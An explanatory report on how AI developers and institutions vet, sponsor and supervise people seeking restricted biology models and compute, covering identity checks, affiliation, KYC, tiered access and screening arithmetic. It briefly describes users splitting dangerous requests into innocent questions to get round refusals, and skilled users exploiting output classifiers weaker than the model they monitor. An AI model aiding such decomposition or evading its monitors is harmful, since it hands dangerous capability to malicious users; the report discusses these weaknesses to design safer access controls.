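# Sponsorship and Trust Criteria for Access to Powerful AI Models and Compute

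## What it means to sponsor someone for AI access

To sponsor someone for AI access is to vouch for them so that they can use an AI model or computing resource that its owner does not offer to the general public. A university may do this for its scientists, an employer for its staff, or a cloud reseller for its customers. The *sponsor* vouches for the *sponsored participant*, the person or organisation that receives access. The *access provider*, usually an AI developer or a cloud company, grants and revokes that access. Sometimes a public authority also sets rules for the other parties or decides for itself who gets access.

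No single law or programme governs sponsorship for AI access under that name. Its elements appear in developers' own schemes, published proposals and older rules for dangerous materials, which use different terms.

### What a participant can get

A *restricted model* is a model, or a less guarded version of one, that a developer offers only to approved users. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-sciences research, is an example. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Users often reach such a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model while it stays on the provider's machines.

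*Compute* means the chips and computing time needed to train or run AI models. Giving someone compute can amount to giving them the model. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that a technically competent person with a model's code, its training data and enough compute can produce a model that performs equally well. Publishing the code and data is therefore cautious only as long as most people can't afford the compute.

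Permission to adapt a model or build on it goes further than permission to use it. Someone who has a model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training, can train it further on new data (fine-tuning), remove its safeguards and share it with others. Some APIs allow fine-tuning without releasing the weights, so the provider can still monitor use and stop it. Carter and Butchello reflect this difference in their criteria. For a medium-risk tool, they would give API access to any identifiable user with a legitimate affiliation, but the full model only to those who also need it. *Development rights* is a convenient name, though not a settled legal term, for permission to use restricted models or large-scale compute to build, train, adapt or test AI systems.

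A sponsor who vouches for someone's "access" therefore leaves much unspecified. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, approval to use GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT does not extend to the API, and API approval covers internal research tools but not products for outside customers. Excluding outside customers limits *onward access*, meaning use by people the provider did not itself approve.

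### Why developers restrict models at all

The same AI capability can help a vaccine laboratory or someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the flagship model without API-level safeguards occasionally included potentially hazardous material in its answers, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. This does not show that anyone could make a weapon from those answers. A virologist might also need exactly that analysis, so refusing all such requests could hinder legitimate research. Cybersecurity requests raise the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced a programme for security researchers,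 gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which can come from someone who means to patch them or someone who means to break in.

If a provider cannot decide from the request alone, it can ask who is making it. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues for this in biology, where searches for similarity to known pathogens miss novel designs and nobody can yet predict reliably whether a new sequence will be toxic. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of what AI models refuse to answer in biology, similarly recommends refusing some material to almost everyone and opening other material to verified scientists under institutional oversight. It adds that checks based on institutional affiliation exist in neighbouring fields, but that nobody has deployed them systematically for AI biosecurity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and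 colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists restricting access to vetted users as one layer of defence, alongside training models to refuse and monitoring their use. None of this helps with a model whose weights anyone can download, as Feldman and colleagues concede.

### A university and its laboratory

In a hypothetical case, a university has a ten-person laboratory that works on influenza vaccines: the head of the laboratory, three postdoctoral researchers, four doctoral students, a technician, and a visiting scholar employed by another institution. They want access to a restricted biology model that predicts how mutations change a virus's behaviour. At first they would only query it through an API. Later they hope to fine-tune it on their own measurements, for which they would also need compute from a cloud company. The model's developer has heard of the university but not of anyone in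 the laboratory.

Feldman and colleagues propose that researchers apply through their home institution, never directly to the company. The head of the laboratory asks the university for a nomination, and the university submits the ten names and the project to the developer. Feldman and colleagues would also let an institution sponsor outsiders, such as the visiting scholar, and they treat a refusal to do so as a warning sign in itself. That inference seems too quick, since a university might turn the scholar down because it dislikes the paperwork or fears the legal exposure, and the developer would have no way to tell whether that was the reason.

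The university assesses the people and the project, and the developer assesses the university. In the scheme of Feldman and colleagues, the developer keeps a list of institutions whose endorsements it accepts, with stricter conditions for joining the list when the model is riskier. This division of labour is attractive because neither party needs to know everything, but it leaves the developer's model at risk if the university judges wrongly.

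Once the developer grants access, the terms determine what the university has vouched for. They might allow ten named people to query the model through the API for influenza vaccine research. Fine-tuning the model or adding an eleventh person would require a new decision. Existing programmes set similar limits. For example, OpenAI warns applicants for GPT-Rosalind that a university email address does not extend one laboratory's approval to every department.

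The split between the two organisations first causes problems in supervision. The developer can see the queries but knows nothing about the people making them. The university knows these people, but Feldman and colleagues accept that it sees little of what they do with the model. Suppose one of the doctoral students generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. An automatic screen flags them, and a reviewer looks up the student's declared purpose, finds influenza vaccines, and lets the work continue. The reviewer would look more closely at the same sequences from someone who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes. But if the student's queries drift over several months towards a virus that the laboratory does not study, the developer sees only the change in queries, and the university has to ask the student the reason. The university's promise to supervise is therefore worth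 little unless the developer tells it what the queries show.

A provider can withdraw access from the student, the laboratory or the whole university. Feldman and colleagues want a human reviewer to decide before anyone loses access. They would cut off entire institutions that repeatedly vouch for problematic users, and they want providers to share their exclusion lists so that someone excluded by one company cannot simply move to another. They leave the appeals process to each provider. This is a serious omission when lists are shared, because one company's mistake could cut off a researcher, or a university with thousands of researchers, from every provider that uses them. A developer can close an API account immediately, but it cannot take back model weights that the laboratory has already downloaded.

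The last step, answering for harm, begins when someone outside the arrangement has been harmed. Under the proposal by Feldman and colleagues, misuse leads to loss of reputation and access. Those are real penalties for a research university, but they don't compensate anyone. An *accountability gap* exists when harm occurs and no party both had the duty to prevent it and can be made to answer for it. Whether the university's sponsorship leaves such a gap depends on exactly what the university promised.

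### Three strengths of vouching

Suppose a university vouches for a visiting scholar, who then lends his login to a friend at a small company. The friend uses the model to design something dangerous, and a third party suffers a loss. What the university owes depends on which of three promises it made when it vouched for the scholar.

The university may only have attested to facts about the person it sponsored, such as that he holds a visiting post and works on the vaccine project. If what it said was true, the university kept its word, even if things turned out badly. A signatory who warrants that a statement is true is responsible for an honest mistake, but one who declares it true "to the best of my knowledge" after reasonable enquiry normally is not.

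If the university promised to supervise, whether it kept that promise depends on what it did between the grant of access and the harm, including whether it reviewed who was using the accounts, acted when the scholar's usage doubled, and told the developer promptly. This is a duty of *due diligence*, which means taking reasonable care in checking and supervising. A university that took such care has met the duty even though the harm occurred.

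A sponsor may instead have guaranteed against loss, in which case it pays even if it was careful. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires all three promises from the applicant organisation. The organisation warrants its answers, undertakes to oversee the access and report misuse within 24 hours, and indemnifies OpenAI against third-party claims from use that breaks the terms. Government bodies are exempt from the indemnity if the law bars them from agreeing to it. The indemnity protects OpenAI, but nobody promises to compensate an injured outsider, who has to rely on the general law.

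Writers on access control tend to use "responsibility" for any of these. Feldman and colleagues, for example, have a sponsoring institution assume "responsibility for ongoing oversight" of an outsider, by which they mean a promise to supervise, backed by the institution's standing rather than its money. A guarantee would give the university a stronger motive to watch the scholar, but it would probably also lead the university to sponsor fewer people, and visitors from elsewhere would be the easiest to drop.

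### Neighbouring arrangements

*Know-your-customer* (KYC) rules require a supplier to establish who its customer is, and often who owns that customer and what it wants the service for. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) describes KYC for biological AI tools as collecting data to verify that a customer is legitimate before serving them. Under direct KYC, the developer itself would check all ten members of the laboratory, and the university would at most confirm an email address.

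The terms are easy to confuse because Feldman and colleagues call their scheme KYC, after the banking practice, although research institutions do the vetting. Banks sometimes rely on another firm's checks, as the international standard allows, but under *Recommendation 17*, as published by the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF), the bank remains ultimately responsible. Feldman and colleagues, by contrast, count it as an advantage that leaving the vetting to institutions reduces the provider's exposure to risk, though they also require the provider to choose institutions well and monitor use. A provider that followed the banking rule in full could rely on the university's vetting of the scholar but would remain responsible for giving him access.

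Under licensing, by contrast, the state gives the permission. Licensing can be combined with sponsorship, as in the US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. Federal law lists the agents and the people it bars, the Department of Justice conducts security risk assessments, and the registered institution then decides who in its own building gets access. The US government has also moved some way towards choosing the users of AI models itself. OpenAI restricted a June 2026 release at President Trump's request, which Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) covers. A "trusted partner" programme followed, which is the subject of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

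An auditor examines an organisation, reports, and leaves. If it certified a laboratory's computer security, it would have no duty to notice someone using a borrowed login later that week. Some engagements last longer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal models and systems so that they could test its safeguards over longer periods. Their task is still to report on OpenAI, and they do not vouch for anyone who seeks access.

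Funding causes the most confusion because companies also call it sponsorship. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to "sponsor access" to GPT-Rosalind for developers of biodefence tools and invites them to "apply for sponsorship". Buntz (2026) repeats the verb in a trade press article, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, successful applicants get free use of the API. OpenAI vets these applicants, but as the provider it does so for itself and doesn't vouch for them to anyone. Similarly, a foundation that paid the laboratory's bill for the biology model would be a sponsor in the everyday sense, but the developer would know no more about the ten people than before.

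## How an applicant's trustworthiness is assessed

Once the developer has the university's ten names, it has to decide whether to trust those people. It can ask for evidence in eight categories: identity, affiliation, authority to apply, purpose, ownership and jurisdiction, security, internal governance, and past conduct. The developer wants to know whether anyone in the laboratory will use the model to do harm, but most of this evidence doesn't directly show that.

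### Identity

Official rules are most detailed on how to assess applicants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the current version of its digital identity guidelines in July 2025, the first major revision since 2017. NIST wrote them mainly for federal agencies, but other organisations can choose to use them.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi et al., 2025) divides proof of identity into three steps. The checking service first collects enough documents and personal details to single out one person. It then confirms that the documents are genuine and the details correct. Finally, it confirms that the documents belong to the applicant, for instance by comparing the applicant's face with the photograph on one of them. How strict the service has to be depends on the identity assurance level (IAL).

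| Level | Documents | Manner of checking | Attacks it aims to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One fair, strong or superior document | Remote or on site, with or without staff present | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, or two strong, or one superior | As at IAL1, with stricter proof that the documents belong to the applicant | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents and social engineering |
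| IAL3 | As at IAL2 | On site with a trained agent, who may attend by video at a controlled kiosk; the service also records a biometric, such as a fingerprint | Also advanced forgery and theft, and applicants who later deny having enrolled |

The grade of a document depends largely on how carefully its issuer checked the holder. A record from a bank that is legally required to identify its customers can be graded fair. A strong document carries a facial image or other biometric, and its issuer is subject to recurring public or regulatory oversight. A superior document also carries data that the issuer has cryptographically signed. Even an identity check therefore relies on vouching, because the service trusts the passport office or bank to have checked the holder properly.

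A check that meets the standard still makes mistakes. Temoshok and colleagues allow an automated document scanner to accept up to 10% of forged documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. If 10,000 honest people applied with genuine documents, a scanner that only just met the limit would reject 1,000 of them, and somebody would have to review their cases by hand. In a remote check, a fraudster can also feed forged video into the connection in place of the camera's picture. Temoshok and colleagues accept that every type of remote check is in some way vulnerable to this.

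If all ten people in the laboratory pass at IAL3, the developer knows that they exist and that they are who they claim to be. It has learnt nothing about their intentions, since a malicious virologist can also have a genuine passport, and Temoshok and colleagues expressly leave decisions about suitability outside their guidelines. The developer also cannot tell from a check at enrolment whether the visiting scholar has lent a friend his login six months later.

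Identity is still worth establishing because nobody can trace or punish misuse without it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, expects ID checks mainly to deter misuse and give investigators a trail to follow after an incident, at a one-off cost of under two dollars per user.

### Affiliation and authority to apply

The usual evidence of affiliation is a working email address at the institution, a staff page or a letter from the personnel office. An email address shows only that the applicant can read messages sent there, because some universities let graduates and former staff keep their addresses, and a thief can take over an account. A letter from the personnel office is better evidence of a current post, but it doesn't show that the post has anything to do with viruses. The university also presumably hired the person for competence, without asking whether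 to trust them with a dangerous tool.

For the riskiest biological material, Wybitul would accept government certification to handle dangerous pathogens. This is more relevant evidence of trustworthiness because an authority has examined the holder's ability to work safely. But a computational biologist who never touches a pathogen may have no reason to get certified, and a certified scientist can still turn malicious.

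Identity and affiliation checks can easily miss whether an applicant has the authority to apply. A doctoral student can prove who she is and where she studies but still have no power to commit the university to anything. NIST's levels don't help here because they cover only natural persons. The developer would want a signed delegation, or confirmation from a university officer reached through contact details it had found independently of the application form.

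Whether the signer needs authority to bind the university depends on what they are signing. Even without permission, the head of the laboratory can truthfully confirm that the ten people work there. But a promise that the university will supervise them, or pay if something goes wrong, must come from someone with the power to bind it. If the head signs such a promise without that power, the university may later argue that it promised nothing, and the developer would find this out only after the harm had occurred.

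### Purpose

Applicants describe their project and may add a grant award, a biosafety committee's approval or earlier publications. Of the eight criteria, purpose is the closest to intent and the easiest to make up. Wybitul points out that adversaries can readily fabricate anything a user types into a chat to explain a request, and the same is true of a paragraph on an application form. A grant award is harder to invent because the developer can check with the funder, though a real grant for influenza vaccines doesn't stop its holder from asking the model about something else.

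An applicant's stated purpose is probably most useful after admission, when a reviewer can check queries against it, but it has to be specific. "Life sciences research" is too broad to help, because almost any biological query fits it. If the stated purpose were "predicting how mutations affect antibody binding in seasonal influenza," a query about a different virus would stand out.

### Ownership and jurisdiction

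A company can supply an extract from the commercial register, a list of shareholders and a declaration of who controls it, and the developer can compare the names with sanctions lists. These documents show who owns the company on paper, but they may not reveal a shareholder who holds shares for somebody else, or a customer so large that the company does whatever it asks. Cloud companies have the same difficulty establishing who ultimately owns a customer. A university has no shareholders, but it may have a major donor, a campus abroad or a laboratory run jointly with a company, and a developer that asked only about ownership would miss these.

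Jurisdiction matters for two reasons that have little to do with the applicant's honesty. A government may be able to compel people or organisations under its control to hand over a model or its outputs. A developer may also be unable to enforce its terms in the courts of the applicant's country, so a promise to pay for harm would be worth much less there. An address and a certificate of incorporation are fair evidence on both points, but nationality is weaker evidence. The visiting scholar's passport doesn't establish where he keeps his data or which court could hear a claim against him, and it isn't evidence of his intentions.

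### Security of the applicant's systems

An honest applicant with careless security can leak a model by accident. The most detailed list of security criteria for outsiders is in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The paper draws on workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total, with three workshops and support from Google. Its criteria are for outside evaluators, meaning companies and independent researchers who test a developer's closed models, so they apply to the influenza laboratory only by analogy.

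Two of their examples show what can go wrong. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In August 2025 Google's threat analysts reported that thieves had stolen the digital tokens that a trusted chatbot, Salesloft's Drift, used to connect to its customers' Salesforce systems, and had used them to extract large volumes of data. The customers had approved the right supplier, but the thieves exploited the access that came with that approval.

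Hurel and colleagues would require an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. They would also have the parties vet the organisation, screen its staff, require a second proof of identity at login and hardware security keys, and set rules for storing and deleting transcripts. Credentials should expire automatically, and someone should look for dormant accounts and work through a checklist when a project ends. At the laboratory, the visiting scholar's access would then end automatically on the last day of his visit.

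The amount of security needed depends on the kind of access. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the outsider sees only the model's answers, from grey-box access to some of its internals and white-box access to all of them. They rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. But they also rate plain querying as high risk for attempts to get round safeguards, and as medium risk for theft, because a user who collects enough answers can train a copy on them. The ratings are based on expert judgement, published research and reported incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

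A security assessment describes a laboratory at one moment. It can establish that the laboratory has hardware keys, but not that people will still use them months later, and it offers little protection if one of the ten people authorised to log in means harm. The RUSI report also leaves it unclear who is accountable for a failure. Hurel and colleagues assign the technical controls to the developer, nearly all the procedural and contractual ones to the developer and evaluator jointly, and none to the evaluator alone. If both parties are responsible for noticing a dormant account, for example, each can say that it expected the other to do so.

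### Internal governance and past conduct

To assess internal governance, the developer asks whether the organisation can control its own people. The university can send its policies, its training records, the name of a responsible officer and the terms of its biosafety committee. These show that it knows what it ought to do, but not that it does it. A better test might be to ask when it last withdrew somebody's access and how long that took. If it has never done so, its staff may all have behaved well, or it may never have checked. This criterion matters most when the sponsor promises to supervise, because it can't keep that promise without the means to supervise.

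Past conduct is the only criterion based on what applicants have done. The developer can check its own logs, earlier suspensions and public findings of misconduct. Shah and colleagues suggest that a provider might restrict users who often trigger its safety monitors. Frequent alarms are a sensible reason to look more closely, but a simple count would penalise the people the programme exists for, since a virologist will trigger a biology monitor more often than someone who doesn't work in biology. A clean record can't rule out future misuse, because someone planning a first offence has one, as does someone who opened the account last week.

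### Matching the check to the request

A developer needn't apply every criterion to everyone. Wybitul proposes access controls under which the answers a user may receive depend on what the user has proved. His starting example is the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which either an honest or a malicious user might ask.

With the help of specialists, the developer sorts sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk, then decides what proof each category requires. In Wybitul's example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an ID check, and answers about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, the system identifies the answer's category and looks up the user's credentials. It can then release the answer, release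 it with closer logging, or refuse and tell the user which proof is missing.

Refusing sensitive requests by default should make one form of attack harder. A user who is refused help modifying a virus can break the task into a series of innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. With default refusal, the user would need credentials to get the sensitive pieces, however cleverly the questions were phrased.

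This depends on recognising the category, and Wybitul considers three ways to do so. A developer could train separate models with different knowledge, which would be robust but might mean maintaining dozens of them. A second method, which is entirely theoretical, is to confine each kind of sensitive knowledge to its own module within one model and monitor when that module is active. An attacker who kept the module inactive would also lose access to its knowledge. Finally, a developer could screen the model's output with separate classifiers, as some already do, but these are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and a skilled user can exploit the difference.

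Wybitul argues that if a developer asks for proof only where the model would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing and some gain an answer. He also argues, less convincingly, that safety need not suffer, because the developer can set the requirements high enough to deter the great majority of adversaries. He assumes this and gives no measurement. Any malicious user who meets the requirements gets answers that the model previously refused to everyone.

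The other part concerns answers that are open today but would require proof in future, which would add friction for honest users. To estimate how much, Wybitul took a million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro versions of Anthropic's Claude and searched their topic labels for words such as "virus" and "immune". The matching topics made up 0.85% of the total. He treats this as an upper limit on the extra friction and compares it with the roughly 0.5% of queries that an existing set of safety classifiers refuses by mistake. The average is reassuring for a developer, but the friction would affect close to all of the influenza laboratory's queries.

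### Screening 10,000 applicants

How much a check achieves depends on how rare malicious applicants are. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a restricted model and 10 of them mean harm. The developer's check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. These rates are invented, and the 90% is probably too high. NIST's 10% limit on false acceptance applies to forged documents, but a malicious applicant can apply with genuine ones.

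| | Applied | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Honest | 9,990 | about 9,490 | about 500 |
| Malicious share | 0.1% | about 0.01% | about 1.8% |

One malicious applicant gets in. The check makes malicious people ten times rarer among those admitted than among those who applied. That is a real gain, but whether it is enough depends on what one person could do with the model. The check also turns away about 500 honest people, and fewer than 2% of those it refuses are malicious.

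So a refusal is very weak evidence against the person refused. It raises the chance that an applicant is malicious from one in a thousand to only less than one in fifty. A developer that treated refusals as findings of bad character, or passed the names to other companies as a blacklist, would be wrong about more than 98% of the people it refused.

The result depends heavily on the number of malicious applicants, which nobody knows in advance. If there were 100 of them, the same check would admit 10 and refuse 90, and about 15% of the people refused would be malicious. A refusal would then be stronger evidence of malice, but the admitted group would include ten times as many malicious people.

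Making the check stricter also excludes more honest applicants. If the developer runs everyone it has admitted through a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks err independently, the expected number of malicious users falls from 1 to 0.1, but the developer refuses about 475 more honest applicants. If both checks look at the same passport and the same project description, a malicious applicant who passed the first will probably pass the second, and the developer will have refused more honest people with little reduction in the expected number of malicious users.

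Malicious applicants can also reapply after being rejected. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being stopped, an applicant has a better than even chance of getting in by the seventh, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody connects them. Identity checks can't detect malice, but they let the developer recognize someone who has applied before.

### What a sponsor's word adds

A sponsor's endorsement is useful to the extent that the sponsor is more likely to give it to an honest person than to a malicious one. Suppose a university would vouch for 90% of its honest researchers but only 20% of any malicious ones, because colleagues have noticed something wrong with the other 80%. Its endorsement would multiply the odds that an applicant is honest by 4.5 (90 divided by 20). If the university would vouch for anyone who asked, the two percentages would be equal and its endorsement wouldn't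 change the odds.

The developer could use this knowledge either to admit more people or to screen them more strictly. Suppose every one of the 10,000 applicants had a sponsor of this quality. If the developer reconsidered the 509 applicants it had refused and admitted those whose sponsors endorsed them, about 450 more honest people would get access, but so would about two more malicious ones, raising the number of malicious users from one to about three. If it instead required an endorsement from everyone who had passed the first check, the expected number of malicious users would fall from one to 0.2, but about 950 more honest applicants would be refused. A programme that advertises sponsorship as both a safeguard and a way to admit more people should say which of these it is using sponsorship for.

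A sponsor's endorsement helps the developer assess an applicant only if the sponsor knows something the developer doesn't. A lab head who has worked beside a postdoctoral researcher for three years may have seen how she handles dangerous samples, whether she hides parts of her work and how she behaves when an experiment goes badly. A personnel officer who has only her passport and CV knows nothing the developer doesn't. If the officer reads those documents the same way the developer does, he will approve an applicant who fooled the developer, so his signature adds nothing to the assessment. The university's promise to supervise her might still be worth having, but the developer shouldn't count it as evidence of her character.

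A developer can find out which of these it is getting by asking the sponsor who has worked with the applicant, for how long, and on what. It is harder to measure how reliable a particular university is as a sponsor, because malicious applicants are rare and may never be discovered. A sponsor could therefore vouch carelessly for years and still have a perfect record.

NIST's guidelines contain a modest version of sponsorship for people who can't prove their identity in the ordinary way. Temoshok and colleagues distinguish a *trusted referee* from an *applicant reference*. The referee is trained to judge such cases and acts for the identity-checking service or for the organisation relying on it. The reference speaks for the applicant, and may vouch for their identity, for particular details or for circumstances such as homelessness. References must prove their own identity to at least the level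 the applicant needs. The service must record their identity and role, and tell them what legal liability their statements might create. It may also demand proof of their relationship to the applicant.

A reference of this kind attests to facts and takes on no duty to supervise anyone afterwards. The guidelines also do not cover using such statements to decide whether an applicant is eligible for a benefit, which is what a sponsor for AI access is supposed to address. A university that nominates its own laboratory falls awkwardly between the two roles. The developer relies on its judgement, as it would on a referee's, but the university is loyal to the applicant, as a reference would be, because the scientists are its own and it gains from their grants and publications.

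### Vouching along a chain

Often the sponsor doesn't know the participant directly. For example, a visiting scholar's employer might vouch for him to the head of the laboratory, who vouches for him to the university, which vouches for him to the developer. If each statement has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86%. With five statements, it would be about 77%.

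That 86% is the chance that the chain contains no mistake, and the scholar may be honest even if it contains one. But the developer hears only from the university, whose 95% sounds like the reliability of the whole chain. The claim also tends to lose detail as it is passed along. The employer may have said only that the scholar works there and has had no disciplinary trouble. By the time this reaches the developer, it may have become "a trusted researcher", though nobody who knew him said that.

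The assumption of independence has a limited effect here. The chain would be right 85% of the time if the three errors never happened together, and 95% of the time if they always did because one forged letter had deceived everybody. Shared errors do far more damage when a developer uses several sponsors to confirm one another. If two sponsors each know the scholar and are each wrong 5% of the time, both will be wrong only once in 400 cases, provided their errors are independent. If both relied on the same CV, they will both be wrong once in 20 cases, and the second endorsement adds no assurance.

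A developer can shorten the chain by asking the employer directly. It can also require each sponsor to pass on the original statement along with its own. Digital signatures help with this, and NIST's rules for superior documents already require the service to trace a signature back to a source it trusts. A signature proves that nobody altered the employer's letter on the way, but not that the employer was right about the scholar.

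### Applicants without an institution

The most serious objection to using affiliation as a criterion is that it excludes capable, honest people. An independent security researcher has no university to nominate her. A retired virologist still has his expertise but no longer holds a post. A scientist may have an excellent employer and get no benefit from it because the developer has never heard of the institutions in her country. In the screening example, these people would be heavily represented among the 500, because their documents look unusual and a large part of what a document check detects is unusual documents.

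Restricting access can also reduce safety. Hurel and colleagues report that developers' strict limits have constrained where and how independent researchers can run meaningful tests, and that decisions about access remain ad hoc. In its summary of the report, RUSI recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. An outsider with no ties to the developer may be well placed to find faults that its staff and regular partners have missed.

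Wybitul concedes that certificates available only in some countries could exclude legitimate researchers. He proposes that developers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, approve people individually by hand. Working with regional authorities would help a scientist whose country has a competent authority that the developer trusts, but it would do little for one whose government is the developer's concern. Manual approval can reach almost anyone, but it takes specialists' time. If each of the 500 honest people refused in the example needed two hours, a single round of applications would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year for one specialist.

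Feldman and colleagues suggest that institutions sponsor outsiders, which would spread that work among the sponsors. But independent researchers would then depend on a favour from a university that takes on risk and gets little in return. A professional society might have more reason to sponsor them, though it would usually know less about their daily work than an employer does.

The developer can take on some of the burden. Under the RUSI scheme, the developer is responsible for providing secure environments from which nobody can export the model. Researchers who work inside one don't need to build their own, which makes the security criterion much easier to meet for someone without an IT department. Hurel and colleagues also list legal protection for good-faith research among the terms an access contract might include. This protection matters most to people without an employer's lawyers.

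These remedies mostly replace an institution's attestation, and do less to replace the oversight it can provide afterwards. A university can question its own researchers about their queries, but nobody can do that with the retired virologist. A developer that admits him has to monitor him more closely itself or give him more limited access, such as queries without fine-tuning, for a few months at a time, with fuller logging. He may reasonably find this unfair, since he has done nothing to prompt it.

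## Research institutions that vouch for their scientists

Most people who want access to a restricted biology model work for an institution. The most explicit proposal for using that affiliation is *Know Your Scientist*, published by Feldman and colleagues in February 2026. There is also a technical reason to rely on user checks in biology. Many biological models work on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, notes that such models have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

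### The three tiers of *Know Your Scientist*

In the first tier, the university confirms the applicant's identity and post, judges whether the proposed use is legitimate, and checks that the applicant is not on a government exclusion list. Feldman and colleagues name three US lists, which cover sanctioned persons, foreign terrorist organisations and companies under export restrictions. They would also exclude anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. The university can't override these exclusions, but it can use its own judgement about everyone else.

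The access provider might decide which institutions to trust by asking whether they have a biosafety committee (which reviews laboratory work with hazardous organisms), whether they do federally funded research under existing oversight rules, and how well they have complied in the past. A small protein model would require few of these checks, far fewer than a model that can design whole genomes. Universities, hospital research centres, government laboratories, non-profit institutes and company research departments could all qualify.

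The provider runs the other two tiers itself. In the second, it compares each sequence the model generates with those of known pathogens and tries to infer what the sequence does. It can withhold a suspicious output until someone reviews it. In the third, it tracks each user over time and adds up signals such as repeated suspicious outputs or unexpected patterns of access. A person reviews the case once the total passes a threshold. Feldman and colleagues don't propose a threshold, because they think providers will have to find workable ones by experience.

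The university sends the provider the researcher's name, confirmation of their post, the declared purpose and its own endorsement. Feldman and colleagues say that a suspicious output can start an inquiry, but they don't say whether the provider must tell the university, how soon, or in what detail. A provider might hesitate to do so because the outputs may contain unpublished research, and because the person who receives the alert might be the head of the laboratory under suspicion. A working agreement would therefore need to name a recipient outside the laboratory.

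Under the proposal, an institution that vouches for a user implicitly accepts responsibility for its vetting, without signing a guarantee. It can lose access if it fails to deal with misconduct by its own researchers or if it repeatedly vouches for problematic users. The first ground is fairer, because a university that acts quickly against a dishonest student can keep its standing.

A rule against repeated bad endorsements needs a threshold, and Feldman and colleagues don't give one. Suppose one approved user in 1,000 misuses a model each year. A university with 2,000 users would have about two cases a year, while an institute with 20 users would have about one every 50 years. A provider that counted cases would punish the university for its size, but one that used the rate of misuse would have almost no data on the institute.

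Providers could adopt all this voluntarily through their terms of service. Feldman and colleagues also suggest that US funders such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) require institutions to control access to biological AI tools as a condition of research grants. Many universities would probably fear losing grants more than losing access to a model. For the riskiest models, Feldman and colleagues consider having a federal body vet individual researchers as well, though they expect this to be the hardest option to carry out.

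### NTI's framework: the developer checks for itself

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security. They propose that the developer, or a platform that hosts its model, check users directly. The user's institution would supply some of the evidence but would not be asked to accept responsibility for the user.

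| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
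| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To establish that the user has a reason for access, the developer checks identity more thoroughly, through a call or an official document, and looks for a link to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, it asks for grant documents or evidence that the institution supports or oversees the work. It can also contact someone else at the institution who knows the plans, though only to confirm the facts.

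The influenza laboratory's model might well belong at level 4. All ten people could then query it through the API after proving their identity and their connection to science, although a first-year doctoral student without publications would need other evidence of that connection. Downloading the model would also require project documents, and Carter and Butchello want the licence to forbid passing it on.

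These checks are milder than those of DNA synthesis companies, which often ask for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer when a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen or toxin. Carter and Butchello ask for less because an AI tool supplies only a design, which somebody still has to make. They note that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

### The Biosecurity Data Levels

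A developer can also restrict what a model learns. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) for newly created data about pathogens. These don't correspond to the biosafety levels that laboratories use, despite the similar name.

| Level | Data | Access control | Technical measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
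| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None, with optional monitoring | None |
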